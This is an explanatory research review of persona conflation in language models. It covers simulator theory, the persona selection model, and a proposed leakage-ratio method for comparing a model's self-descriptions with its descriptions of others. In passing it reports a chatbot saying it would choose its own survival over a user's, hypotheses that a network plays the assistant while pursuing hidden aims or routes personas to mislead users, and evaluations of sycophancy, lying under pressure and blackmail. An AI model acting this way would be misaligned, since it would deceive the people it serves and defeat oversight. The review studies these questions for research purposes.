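# Persona conflation in language models: does a model describe itself differently from other people?

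## What a language model describes when it says "I"

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. People often ask them whether they are cautious, whether they would lie and which tasks they prefer. They answer in the first person, and it isn't obvious what "I" refers to.

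A persona is a character whose traits and manner a language model can reproduce in text. The assistant persona is the default character that answers users after a developer has trained the model to be a chat assistant. When a chat assistant writes "I am cautious", the sentence may describe that assistant in particular. It may also be a generic self-description that fits AI assistants in general equally well. Or it may fit whatever character the model is currently inclined to produce, in which case the same model might also call a dentist or a sea captain cautious. This last possibility can lead to persona conflation, in which a model attributes the same trait to itself and another individual when there are grounds for it in only one of the two cases.

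### One predictor, many speakers

Training text comes from many people who disagree with each other. Information about who is probably writing a page helps predict how it continues. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this with a toy encyclopedia. Three types of author write equal shares of its articles. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

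Taken together, the articles that the network then produced were as contradictory as the original encyclopedia, but most did not contradict themselves. About 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network had also encoded the author's type internally, although the data did not label it. A linear classifier could identify the type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average state for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

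He draws two claims from this and from a survey of work on real models. A language model sometimes infers a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably produced the text so far, and that representation then shapes what the model writes next. What the model does not have, on this account, is a set of beliefs of its own. There is no fact about whether the toy network "believes" an A-type proposition until some context has settled which author is writing. (Real authors do more than list facts, of course, and Andreas grants that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than the toy does.)

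A few months earlier, a writer known as janus had introduced the terms that caught on. The model is a *simulator*, and the characters that appear in its text are *simulacra*. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* illustrates the idea with an anecdote. A user asked GPT, OpenAI's text predictor, a question and got a dumb answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart one. The second prompt had GPT continue a text about a clever machine, rather than just a text containing a question. This is a single second-hand story, but if it is accurate, the dumb answer was poor evidence of what the model could do.

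*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the picture to chat. A developer turns a raw text predictor into a dialogue agent by placing a hidden preamble before the user's words. The preamble describes a helpful assistant and usually includes sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say, so the system plays the part. The paper compares this to improvised theatre, because the system has no script and starts without a settled character.

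Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. No object had been chosen before that reply, and the earlier answers had only narrowed the set of objects compatible with the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the chatbot's character, which they describe as a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

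Nearly all the characters who refer to themselves in training text are human, so the word "I" carries human associations. Shanahan and colleagues cite a reported exchange in which Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. They see no need to posit a self that wants to survive, since characters under threat often say such things. What would count as survival also depends on the character, because different characters could hold different theories of selfhood. One might try to save the servers, while another might try to save the conversation in progress.

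They also propose a rough check for made-up answers, which is to regenerate the reply many times and see how much it varies. If a model calls itself cautious in all of a hundred samples, the context has consistently produced a cautious character. But the check doesn't show whether that caution is a fact about this model or about every character the model now produces.

### How one speaker becomes the default

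Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have only been pre-trained on general text. They said it was unclear how further training would affect their account. But the assistants that people use have all had further training. The general technique is fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a small set of examples. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. When asked about unrelated topics, it sometimes answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38.

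In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named one account of what this does in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and they credit the underlying idea to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, without changing what kind of thing the model is.

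The formal statement, which appears in full in a forum copy of the post, *the persona selection model*, is Bayesian in spirit. Pre-training leaves the model with a distribution over personas, and so with various hypotheses about what the assistant is like (helpful? rude? manipulative?). Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a response *y*, and it counts as evidence. Hypotheses that predicted the response gain weight and the others lose it. Writing *h* for a hypothesis about the assistant, one can put it as

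$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h).$$

The bird-name result fits this explanation. Someone who uses nineteenth-century bird names is more likely than most people to be living in the nineteenth century, so the examples make the model give more weight to "the assistant is a person of that period", which leads it to say that there are 38 states.

The account also explains some odd uses of the first person. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues interpret the assistant in these cases as a character assembled largely from human ones, whose human traits sometimes show. The statements are false of the system that produced them, so they are a warning that a fluent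 self-description can come entirely from the training text.

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory would have fit the opposite results just as well. The reader's example was emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples such as insecure code. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, the reader argued, so the theory could also have explained a model that stayed benign after such training. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate, with security holes that appear for no apparent reason, and also cited the bird example. The reader did not accept the first point but admitted that the bird example is harder to explain away. The objection seems at least half right. A theory this flexible gains support mainly from predictions made in advance,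 and so far it has mainly explained results that were already known.

There is better evidence that the assistant is the default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then found the main direction along which the roles differ. The ordinary assistant lies almost at one end of it, 0.03 from the edge if the full range of roles has length 1. Professional roles such as reviewer and consultant lie towards the same end, with bards and ghosts at the other.

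The same work uses a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to push its output towards a concept or trait. A model told to act as a lawyer will typically reply that it is a language model and can help with legal questions. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the assistant end of this direction, models became more likely to take on such roles completely and stop identifying as an AI. With a stronger push, the models often adopted a mystical, theatrical voice. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant persona.

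*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller check. It compares the task preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B with no persona instruction and with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Over a sample of 200 tasks, the two sets of preferences correlated at 0.975. At least for this model, leaving the persona unspecified gives much the same preferences as asking for the assistant.

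### Whether anything else drives behaviour

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the assistant persona explains. Their range of views runs from the "operating system" view to the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled alien. In the operating system view, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, and any goals belong to the characters. In the shoggoth view, the network has aims of its own and plays the assistant for reasons that people may be unable to understand. If the first view is right, a true description of the assistant almost fully describes how the system will act. Under the second, "I am cautious" could be true of the assistant but no help in predicting what the network will do.

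The "router" view lies between them. It holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which persona speaks. Marks and colleagues give an example that should trouble anyone who studies self-reports. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's "I don't know" would be sincere, but it would still give the user a false belief about what the system knows.

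Marks and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on the dispute, though they don't think it settles much. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the *user's* voice, in which the user is about to flip a coin. Heads means a probability problem about dice, tails means a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The lean towards the favoured task persisted over 50 variants, built from five tasks the assistant favours and five it disfavours, with the sides of the coin swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pre-trained base model typically stayed near 50%.

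So the assistant's preferences appeared where the assistant was not speaking. On the shoggoth view, the network may have adopted those preferences as its own. Another possibility is that the network has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like. Defenders of the operating system view have a third explanation, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". On this account, post-training strengthens the assistant's traits in everything the network writes, possibly in every character it plays. If this happens with preferences about tasks, it could happen with any other trait that training gives the assistant.

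The balance between these views may also shift over time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025, and that models with much more of it might become less persona-like. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks) comes to outweigh pre-training. Another commenter on the forum copy argued that the distinction between the assistant and the model starts to break down at that stage of the scenario.

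Philosophers also debate which entity "I" could name. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider the model as a set of weights, a particular piece of hardware running it, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. They prefer the last of these and add two candidates based on personas. Experimenters can test whether a model's answer changes when the question is about somebody else without first settling what "I" names.

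### The risk-taker's answer

Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to state a tendency that its training examples showed but never described. For example, researchers might fine-tune a model on choices between a safe payment and a gamble, where the gamble is always the right answer and no example contains the word "risk" or a similar term. When they then ask the model about its attitude to risk, it calls itself a risk-taker. Researchers have obtained answers of this kind, which might mean that the model has learned something about itself.

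The fine-tuning changed how the assistant behaves, and the model's description of the assistant may have changed to match. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have made risk-taking characters more probable in general, so that the model now tends to give a risk-loving answer to any question about anyone's attitude to risk. The self-description would then be correct only by accident. This would be trait leakage, the form of conflation in which a trait trained into the assistant persona also appears in what the model says about others.

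The persona selection model is compatible with both accounts. Its formal statement concerns hypotheses about the assistant, so on a strict reading the evidence from the gambles affects only those hypotheses. The paper also allows for persona leakage, which would spread the change to other characters. Both versions predict the same answer to "Are you a risk-taker?", so repeating that question cannot distinguish them.

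*llms roleplay characters*, an opinion piece from an Effective Altruism forum, points out that developers also train the assistant in what to say about itself, including that it is an AI and perhaps that it therefore has no feelings. A model that has recently come to prefer gambles might still reply that, as an AI, it has no attitude to risk. An experimenter would learn something about the earlier training from that reply, but very little about whether the model could have reported the new tendency.

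### Describing a character and playing one

A model can describe its own traits ("Are you cautious?"), describe someone else's ("Is the captain of this ship cautious?"), or speak as someone else ("You are the captain of this ship. Are you cautious?"). Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating these three tasks. The last question is about the captain, even though it is addressed to "you", so an "I" in the reply is no more a self-description than an actor's "I" is.

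People who build dialogue systems have had to separate playing a character from talking about one for practical reasons. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) treats them as separate tasks. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) grades replies to role prompts from 0 to 3. The two lowest grades go to replies that identify the speaker as an AI and show nothing of the role. A reply gets a 2 if the speaker still identifies as an AI but has some of the role's attributes, and a 3 if the model plays the role fully. The grade depends on who the speaker claims to be, so a model that refuses to answer while speaking as a pirate still gets a 3.

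*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) describes an experiment in which what a model claimed as its own writing depended on the persona it was playing. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. Asvin G. then showed the summaries to the same model, either as the plain assistant or under one of the personas, and asked whether it had written them. The plain assistant claimed the librarian's summaries at a rate of 0.89 and the pirate's at 0.05, though the same network had written all of them. Each persona claimed its own summaries at a higher rate than any other persona did, with an average of 0.78.

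The model's "I" did not follow the character completely. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own at a rate of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's at only 0.30. For the personas least like the assistant, the best predictor of such claims was how much more predictable a text was for the persona than for the assistant. G. tried replacing the assistant with 22 other personas in this comparison, and none predicted the claims as consistently. These are correlations from a single model, and he has not identified the circuits behind them. Still, they suggest that the assistant remains a reference point even while the model speaks as a pirate, and that telling the model to answer as someone else does not fully remove the assistant's influence.

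Describing a character and playing it also affect each other. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data described Pangolin as somebody else and contained no examples of it responding in German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

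The gambling case goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to description, and the three acts are easy to confuse there. Suppose someone asks the fine-tuned model whether a retired accountant would accept a certain bet, and it answers that she would. The model's representation of retired accountants may have changed, or the model may have given its own choice and attributed it to her, which is closer to speaking for itself than to describing her.

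## How to set up the comparison between self and others

The model's answer about the retired accountant means little unless the experimenter also knows how the model described her before the fine-tuning, and how it described itself before and after. The question about her is a third-person control, meaning the same question asked about someone else to test whether the answer depends on being about the model. To set up the comparison, the experimenter chooses a trait, writes matched questions, chooses whom to ask about, and asks every question before and after training the trait into the model.

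### The trait and the questions

Attitude to risk is a good trait to start with. Researchers can convey it through examples without naming it, and they can check it in behaviour by seeing whether a model takes a gamble. It also seems fairly stable. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models kept their rank relative to the others across very different tasks, including steering a drone under uncertainty and allocating care to patients. Honesty would be a worse choice because developers already train assistants to present themselves as honest, which leaves little room for them to describe themselves as more honest.

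The questions should measure only that trait. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) instead used twelve questions written for the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to draw out risk-seeking and risk-averse answers. Three of the twelve concern planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks, so the risk-seeking answers came out as spontaneous and the risk-averse ones as well organised. A score based on such questions could rise because a model had become less organised, even if it was no more risk-seeking.

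Each question then needs a version for every individual in the comparison, with only the name and grammar changed. "Would you take 50 points for certain, or an even chance of 120?" becomes "Would my friend Maria take 50 points for certain, or an even chance of 120?" A question about staking a month's salary would be a bad choice because the model might reply that an AI has no salary, and its answers about itself and Maria would then differ for a reason unrelated to risk. The answer options need the same changes as the questions. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) changed "Me" to "Them" in every option when it adapted a questionnaire about values for simulated people.

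The comparison needs more than one question, because a single question can have quirks of its own. The best evidence comes from *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* by Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026). They gave 41 models a questionnaire about inner life in three versions: mostly existing questions, paraphrases of them, and new questions on the same themes. The models answered both as themselves and as a typical person. For each question, the researchers calculated how much more the models differed from each other when answering as themselves than when answering as a typical person. The correlation between these values and those from an earlier study was 0.54 for the original questions, 0.39 for the paraphrases and only 0.11 for the new questions. Scores averaged over 24 questions were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.84 between versions.

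A base model may not answer questions at all, so *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) measures the probability a model assigns to each of three matched sentences, such as "I feel anxious today", "You feel anxious today" and "I run on GPUs today". The first two differ only in the pronoun, while the first and third differ in what they attribute to "I". The method works on any model whose probabilities are available, but a model can assign a sentence a high probability without ever giving it as an answer.

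### Whom to ask about

A study can ask the model to describe itself, AI assistants in general, another named AI, the user, a friend, a stranger or a fictional character. Including several of these is worthwhile because they are useful for different things.

Researchers can check whether a model's self-description is generic by also asking it about AI assistants in general. If the model calls itself a risk-taker and now describes AI assistants as a class the same way, its answer may not be about itself in particular. Asking about another named AI, such as a competitor's chatbot, makes the check more specific. But a rise in either score isn't clearly a mistake. Learning that it likes gambles gives the model evidence about one AI assistant, so a small change in how it rates similar systems might be reasonable.

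That excuse is much weaker for people. Nothing in the fine-tuning data concerns Maria, and a stranger ("someone who lives in Leeds") doesn't even have a connection to the user. If the stranger's score rises as much as Maria's, closeness to the conversation doesn't explain why the trait carries over. For a fictional character well known for caution, there is a right answer, so a model that starts to call the character reckless is plainly wrong. The user is the most awkward choice, because the model has the user's own messages as evidence and may also flatter the user.

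All these questions should ask the model to describe the individual, not to role-play as them. Each question should start a new conversation, as in Plisiecki and colleagues' work. Otherwise, a model that has just called itself a gambler may call Maria one too because the word appears earlier in the conversation.

### Why a single round of questions is not enough

Suppose a model with no special fine-tuning scores 70 out of 100 for caution when it describes itself and 70 when it describes Maria. These scores fit three explanations. The model may be projecting its own caution onto her. Or it may have a general picture of how a sensible person or assistant behaves and use it for both descriptions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) defends a version of this second explanation, arguing that what language models say about themselves is generic. Or the model and most people may really be cautious,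 in which case both answers are right.

Psychologists have long hypothesized a consensus effect, in which people project their own preferences onto others. This effect isn't safe to assume even in humans. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making choices and predicting other people's choices. The correlations between the preferences they showed in the two roles ranged from about -0.09 to 0.20, and none was statistically significant.

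A difference between how a model describes itself and how it describes other people is also hard to interpret. Plisiecki and colleagues found that base models, which haven't been trained to be assistants, agreed with statements of distress more readily as a simulated person than as themselves, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap can't reflect knowledge of what assistant training had done to them.

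Training the trait into the model helps because the experimenter then knows what has changed. The model takes more gambles than before, while Maria is the same. If only the model's self-description changes, it tracks the model in a way that the description of Maria does not. If both descriptions change, there is trait leakage. If neither description changes even though the model's choices did, the self-description probably comes from a general picture that the training did not change.

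Even so, leakage alone doesn't show how the trait reached Maria. The model could be projecting its new self-description onto her, or the training could have changed how it represents everyone, including itself. The pattern across several individuals gives some indication of which happened, but the scores can't prove it.

### Calculating the leakage ratio

Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the model's average scores for itself before and after training, and let $O_0$ and $O_1$ be its scores for another individual. The changes are

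$$\Delta_{\text{self}} = S_1 - S_0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{other}} = O_1 - O_0.$$

Two numbers summarise them. One is the difference, $\Delta_{\text{self}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}$, which is how much further the self-description moved. The other is the leakage ratio,

$$L = \frac{\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{self}}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the other person's score did not change, and a ratio of 1 means it moved as far as the model's own score. The ratio exceeds 1 if the other person's score moved further than the model's, and is negative if the two scores moved in opposite directions.

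Any further training can change how a model handles short answers or numbers, so some of the change in its answers may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the trait. To control for this, the experimenter fine-tunes a second copy of the original model on examples with the same format but without the trait, such as gambles where the risky option is right half the time. The experimenter then subtracts the control model's changes from those of the model trained on the trait.

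In an invented example, a model rates itself and a friend on a scale from 0 (never takes a risk) to 100 (always does). Before training, it gives itself 40 and the friend 45. Afterwards it gives itself 85 and the friend 63, so the raw changes are 45 and 18. The control fine-tune adds 3 points to the self-rating and 5 to the friend's rating. Subtracting these leaves corrected changes of 42 and 13, so the difference is 29 and the leakage ratio is 13/42, or 0.31. Without the correction, the ratio would have been 18/45, or 0.40.

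(Because both copies start from the same model, the corrected change is just the trained score minus the control score: 85 − 43 for the model and 63 − 50 for the friend. The scores from before training cancel out. They are still worth collecting, since they reveal how much the control itself moved and how much room each score had to rise.)

Two more invented models also have a corrected rise of 42 for self, but their corrected rises for the friend are 2 and 40.

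| Invented model | Change for self | Change for friend | Difference | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 13 | 29 | 0.31 |
| B | 42 | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| C | 42 | 40 | 2 | 0.95 |

If all three models start at 40 and their control fine-tunes have the same effect, then all three rate themselves at 85 after training. An experimenter who asked each model only about itself would record the same success for all three. But model B has changed almost only its description of itself, while model C has also raised its rating of a friend by nearly as much, even though it learned nothing about that friend.

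Questionnaires can show large changes in a model's scores for itself after fine-tuning. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) covers models fine-tuned towards narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Differences between the groups of models accounted for 65% of the variation in the combined score for those traits. Results like this belong in the table's "change for self" column, and they don't limit how large or small the change for others could be.

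Real control fine-tunes are messier than the invented one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes one control trained to seek risk and another trained to be neutral about it. The original version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave risk-seeking answers at a rate of 0.509 on a set of test questions, compared with 0.801 for the risk-seeking version and 0.524 for the risk-neutral one. The neutral training barely changed that rate, but it lowered the rate of *risk-averse* answers from 0.529 to 0.440. The risk-seeking version's score on a test of wealth-seeking also fell, from 0.790 to 0.527. It would be sensible to ask about a few traits that nobody meant to train.

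### A real pair of models

Plisiecki and colleagues come closest to this design. They asked open models the same questions before and after post-training, once with the model answering as itself and once as a simulated person. They had usable results for 67 such pairs. One of their two scales covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and similar things that assistants usually disclaim.

The clearest case is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its score for itself on this scale fell from 0.47 before post-training to 0.08 after it, while the gap between the simulated person and the model went from -0.02 to +0.37. Adding the gap to the self-score puts the simulated person at about 0.45 both times, so the leakage ratio is about zero. This reconstruction is rough because the gap uses only the questions where agreement means more distress, while the self-score uses all 24. Still, a drop of 0.39 in the self-score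 with hardly any change in the simulated person's score looks much more like model B than model C.

One reason for caution is that the simulated person is a role the model plays, so the comparison is between two ways of speaking in the first person. Another is that there was no control fine-tune. The format also changed between the two rounds. Base models received a plain prompt and could output only numbers on the answer scale, whereas finished assistants received the questions in a chat template, the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. This difference could matter a lot. Šekrst found that small chat models mostly went back to their base versions' self-descriptions without the template, and that leaving it out affected the answers more than any rewording she tried. An experimenter who fine-tunes an existing assistant can avoid this problem by using the same template throughout.

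The results also show why it is better to report all the scores than just the gap between self and other. Across models, the gap was strongly negatively correlated with the self-score (-0.84 to -0.94). Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated from the self-score, so a low self-score tends to produce a large gap whatever the score for others. The researchers rely on the underlying scores for this reason.

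### When the wording does the work

A bias that adds the same amount to every score cancels out, because it is present both before and after training. A bias distorts the comparison when it affects one individual more than another in a way that limits how far a score can move, or when fine-tuning changes the bias itself.

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) shows how much the wording of a question can matter when the person being judged stays the same. Three small chat models wrote messages from imaginary users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". When human raters compared pairs of messages, their judgments mostly matched the intended traits, so the text did carry evidence of them. Each model then judged from its own messages whether the writer was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. One version of the question asked "What is your impression of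 me?", and the other asked about "the author of the following text". The "me" here is the user, so neither version asks the model to describe itself.

Llama-3.1-8B answered "warm" for 96% of the messages with "me" and 53% with "the author". The figures were 100% and 21% for Llama-3.2-1B, and 99% and 68% for OLMo-2-7B. This politeness lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B matched the intended warmth 52% of the time with "me", about as good as guessing, and 81% of the time with "the author". Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations identified warmth with 80 to 90% accuracy, so the information was available inside the models.

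The pronoun may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. The "me" version gave the message first and asked the question in a separate turn, while the "author" version put the question and then the text in a single turn. Both versions also list the positive word before the negative one. Deas and McKeown suggest that post-training may bring out the tendency to favour the user, because models without chat training don't necessarily have it. Their figures only partly support this, since most of those models called nearly every writer warm and competent in both versions, which doesn't indicate good judgement.

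The comparison between self and others should keep everything but the individual fixed, including the order of the text and the number of turns. It should also include controls other than the user. If the trait is flattering and the user's score starts at 96, that score has little room to rise.

### Flattering answers

Self-flattery is an old problem in questionnaires. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea of social desirability to the psychologist Allen Edwards, who in 1953 described how people's likelihood of claiming a trait is related to how desirable they judge it.

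*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same thing in models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new session for every batch. As the batches grew from one question to twenty, the answers became more flattering, in GPT-4's case by more than a standard deviation of human scores. The better models could usually recognize five random questions as part of a personality test. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions at a time.

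Shuffling and paraphrasing the questions hardly reduced the bias, but reversing them, so that agreement meant less of the trait, cut it by about half. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the work, co-author Johannes Eichstaedt recommends tasks such as the trust game, where researchers observe what a model does instead of asking what it is like. Such tasks are a good way to confirm that the fine-tuning worked, but they can't replace the self-description, which is what is being tested.

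Asking a model to choose between two equally desirable statements leaves less room for self-flattery than asking it to rate one statement at a time. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested both formats on nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly shifted the ratings in all 45 combinations of model and trait, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant when the models chose between statements of nearly equal desirability. The paired format recovered the known personalities somewhat less well, though it also collected half as many answers (30 choices against 60 ratings). Because the models were told to impress, the shifts show how much self-flattery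 each format allows, which may be more than a model would offer unprompted.

A suitable pair of descriptions for attitude to risk might be "enjoys a bold bet" and "keeps something in reserve". Both sound good, so a bias towards flattering answers doesn't favour either.

A leakage ratio can be too high if the model flatters itself more than it flatters others. Suppose the fine-tuned model has learned to gamble but the assistant still presents itself as prudent, so its self-score rises by only 15 instead of the 42 that a frank answer would have given. If the model doesn't also make the friend sound prudent, her score still rises by 13, and the ratio is 0.87 instead of 0.31. There is decent evidence for some such asymmetry. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites work in which models avoided claiming less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but revealed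 them in response to indirect prompts.

### Yes, no and the order of options

Language models don't always share people's tendency to agree with survey questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned questions with two named options into yes/no questions. In English, this moved all five models towards "no". Four of the five still moved towards "no" when the question was "Do you disagree...?", where "no" has the opposite meaning. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish and used only legal texts, so the result may not hold generally. An experimenter should therefore measure the direction of the bias rather than assume it. The simplest way is to write half the questions so that "yes" is the cautious answer.

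Training can change this bias too, so it is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary survey. A model that has become more likely to say "yes" will agree that it, Maria and strangers all like risk, and the result will look like leakage. Plisiecki and colleagues' data contain a similar effect. Across their 67 pairs, the changes on their two scales had a correlation of 0.26, which fell to -0.03 once they adjusted for changes in yes-saying. They measured yes-saying with only four questions, so the adjustment is rough.

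The order of the options causes a similar problem. If the gamble was always option A in the fine-tuning examples, the model may simply have learned to answer "A". Everyone will then seem to love risk whenever the risky option comes first, and the leakage ratio will be close to 1 even though no trait has spread. Randomising the order in both the training examples and the test avoids this.

The required form of an answer can change its content. Šekrst asked a small chat model whether it was conscious, and it answered no in 23 of 25 samples. When she asked for one word with no hedging, it answered no in 15 and yes in 9. Questions about the model and about Maria should therefore have the same length limits and rules on hedging.

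### Ceilings and small denominators

If the friend had started at 80 instead of 45 and the trait had spread to her completely, her score should have risen by 42, but it could have risen by only 20 before reaching 100. The ratio would have been 0.48, and complete leakage would have looked partial. It is therefore best to choose questions where all the scores start near the middle of the scale. If the score is the percentage of risky answers, the experimenter can also convert it to log-odds, the logarithm of the number of risky answers divided by the number of cautious ones, which has no upper limit. Points and log-odds can give different results even far from the ends of the scale. In the invented example, the ratio of the raw changes is 0.40 in points but 0.34 in log-odds, so a report should state which unit it uses.

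A ratio also becomes unstable when the number at the bottom is small. If the errors in the two changes are independent and have standard errors $\sigma_{\text{other}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{self}}$, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

$$\sigma_L \approx |L| \sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{other}}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{self}}}{\Delta_{\text{self}}}\right)^2}.$$

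If the self-score rises by 42 points and the friend's by 13, each with a standard error of 4, the ratio is 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.10. If the changes are only 6 and about 1.9 points, with the same standard errors, the ratio is still 0.31, but it is too imprecise to be useful. Its standard error is about 0.70, and the approximation used to calculate it is no longer reliable. When the self-description has barely moved, it is better to report the two changes and leave out the ratio. Ideally, the experimenter decides in advance how large the change in the self-score must be before calculating a ratio.

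### Facts that justify the answer

Persona conflation requires grounds for the trait in only one of the two cases. If the prompt describes Maria as climbing mountains without ropes, that is a good reason to call her a risk-taker, and doing so isn't conflation. Less obvious clues also count as grounds. "Your closest friend" suggests a similar character, since friends are often alike, and a job title such as "trader" or "actuary" can also suggest what someone is like.

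Clues that appear both before and after training mostly cancel out, but a very strong one may fix the answer so firmly that no leakage could show. The experimenter can address this by asking about Maria twice, once with only her name and once with a mild fact that suggests caution, such as that she compares insurance policies before every holiday. If her score rises when only her name is given, the model could be filling a gap with whatever is now most available to it. If it rises just as much when the prompt gives a reason for caution, the trained trait is overriding evidence about her.

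## Testing an ordinary model: is its self-description about itself?

Most self-descriptions come from models that nobody has fine-tuned towards a particular trait, so there is no before and after to compare. An experimenter can still measure how such a model and others behave, then check whether the model's self-description fits its own behaviour better than theirs. If the description fits all the models about equally well, it is generic.

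### Predicting measured behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, turns this check into a prediction task. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two settings each, with step-by-step reasoning switched off and with a little allowed, making twelve entries in total. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, exam knowledge, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and drastic acts such as blackmail. Each evaluation is divided into conditions, and the model has to predict the rate measured in each condition.

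In the sycophancy evaluation, which tests whether a model gives in to the user, each condition is one exam subject. The model answers twenty multiple-choice questions in the subject. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is right. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. Blandfort and Pawar asked models in how many of 100 such situations they would change their answer, and compared the replies with the measured rates.

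The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the behaviour, and about 0 if there is no relation. It ignores the overall level, so a model that gives in 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in three subjects would get a perfect score for predicting 1%, 3% and 5%. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores zero. Blandfort and Pawar averaged these scores over all combinations of model and evaluation, leaving out those where the behaviour was too noisy or never varied. GPT-5.5, for instance, took the harmful action in none of the 24 conditions that tested for blackmail and similar acts, so there was no pattern for it to predict.

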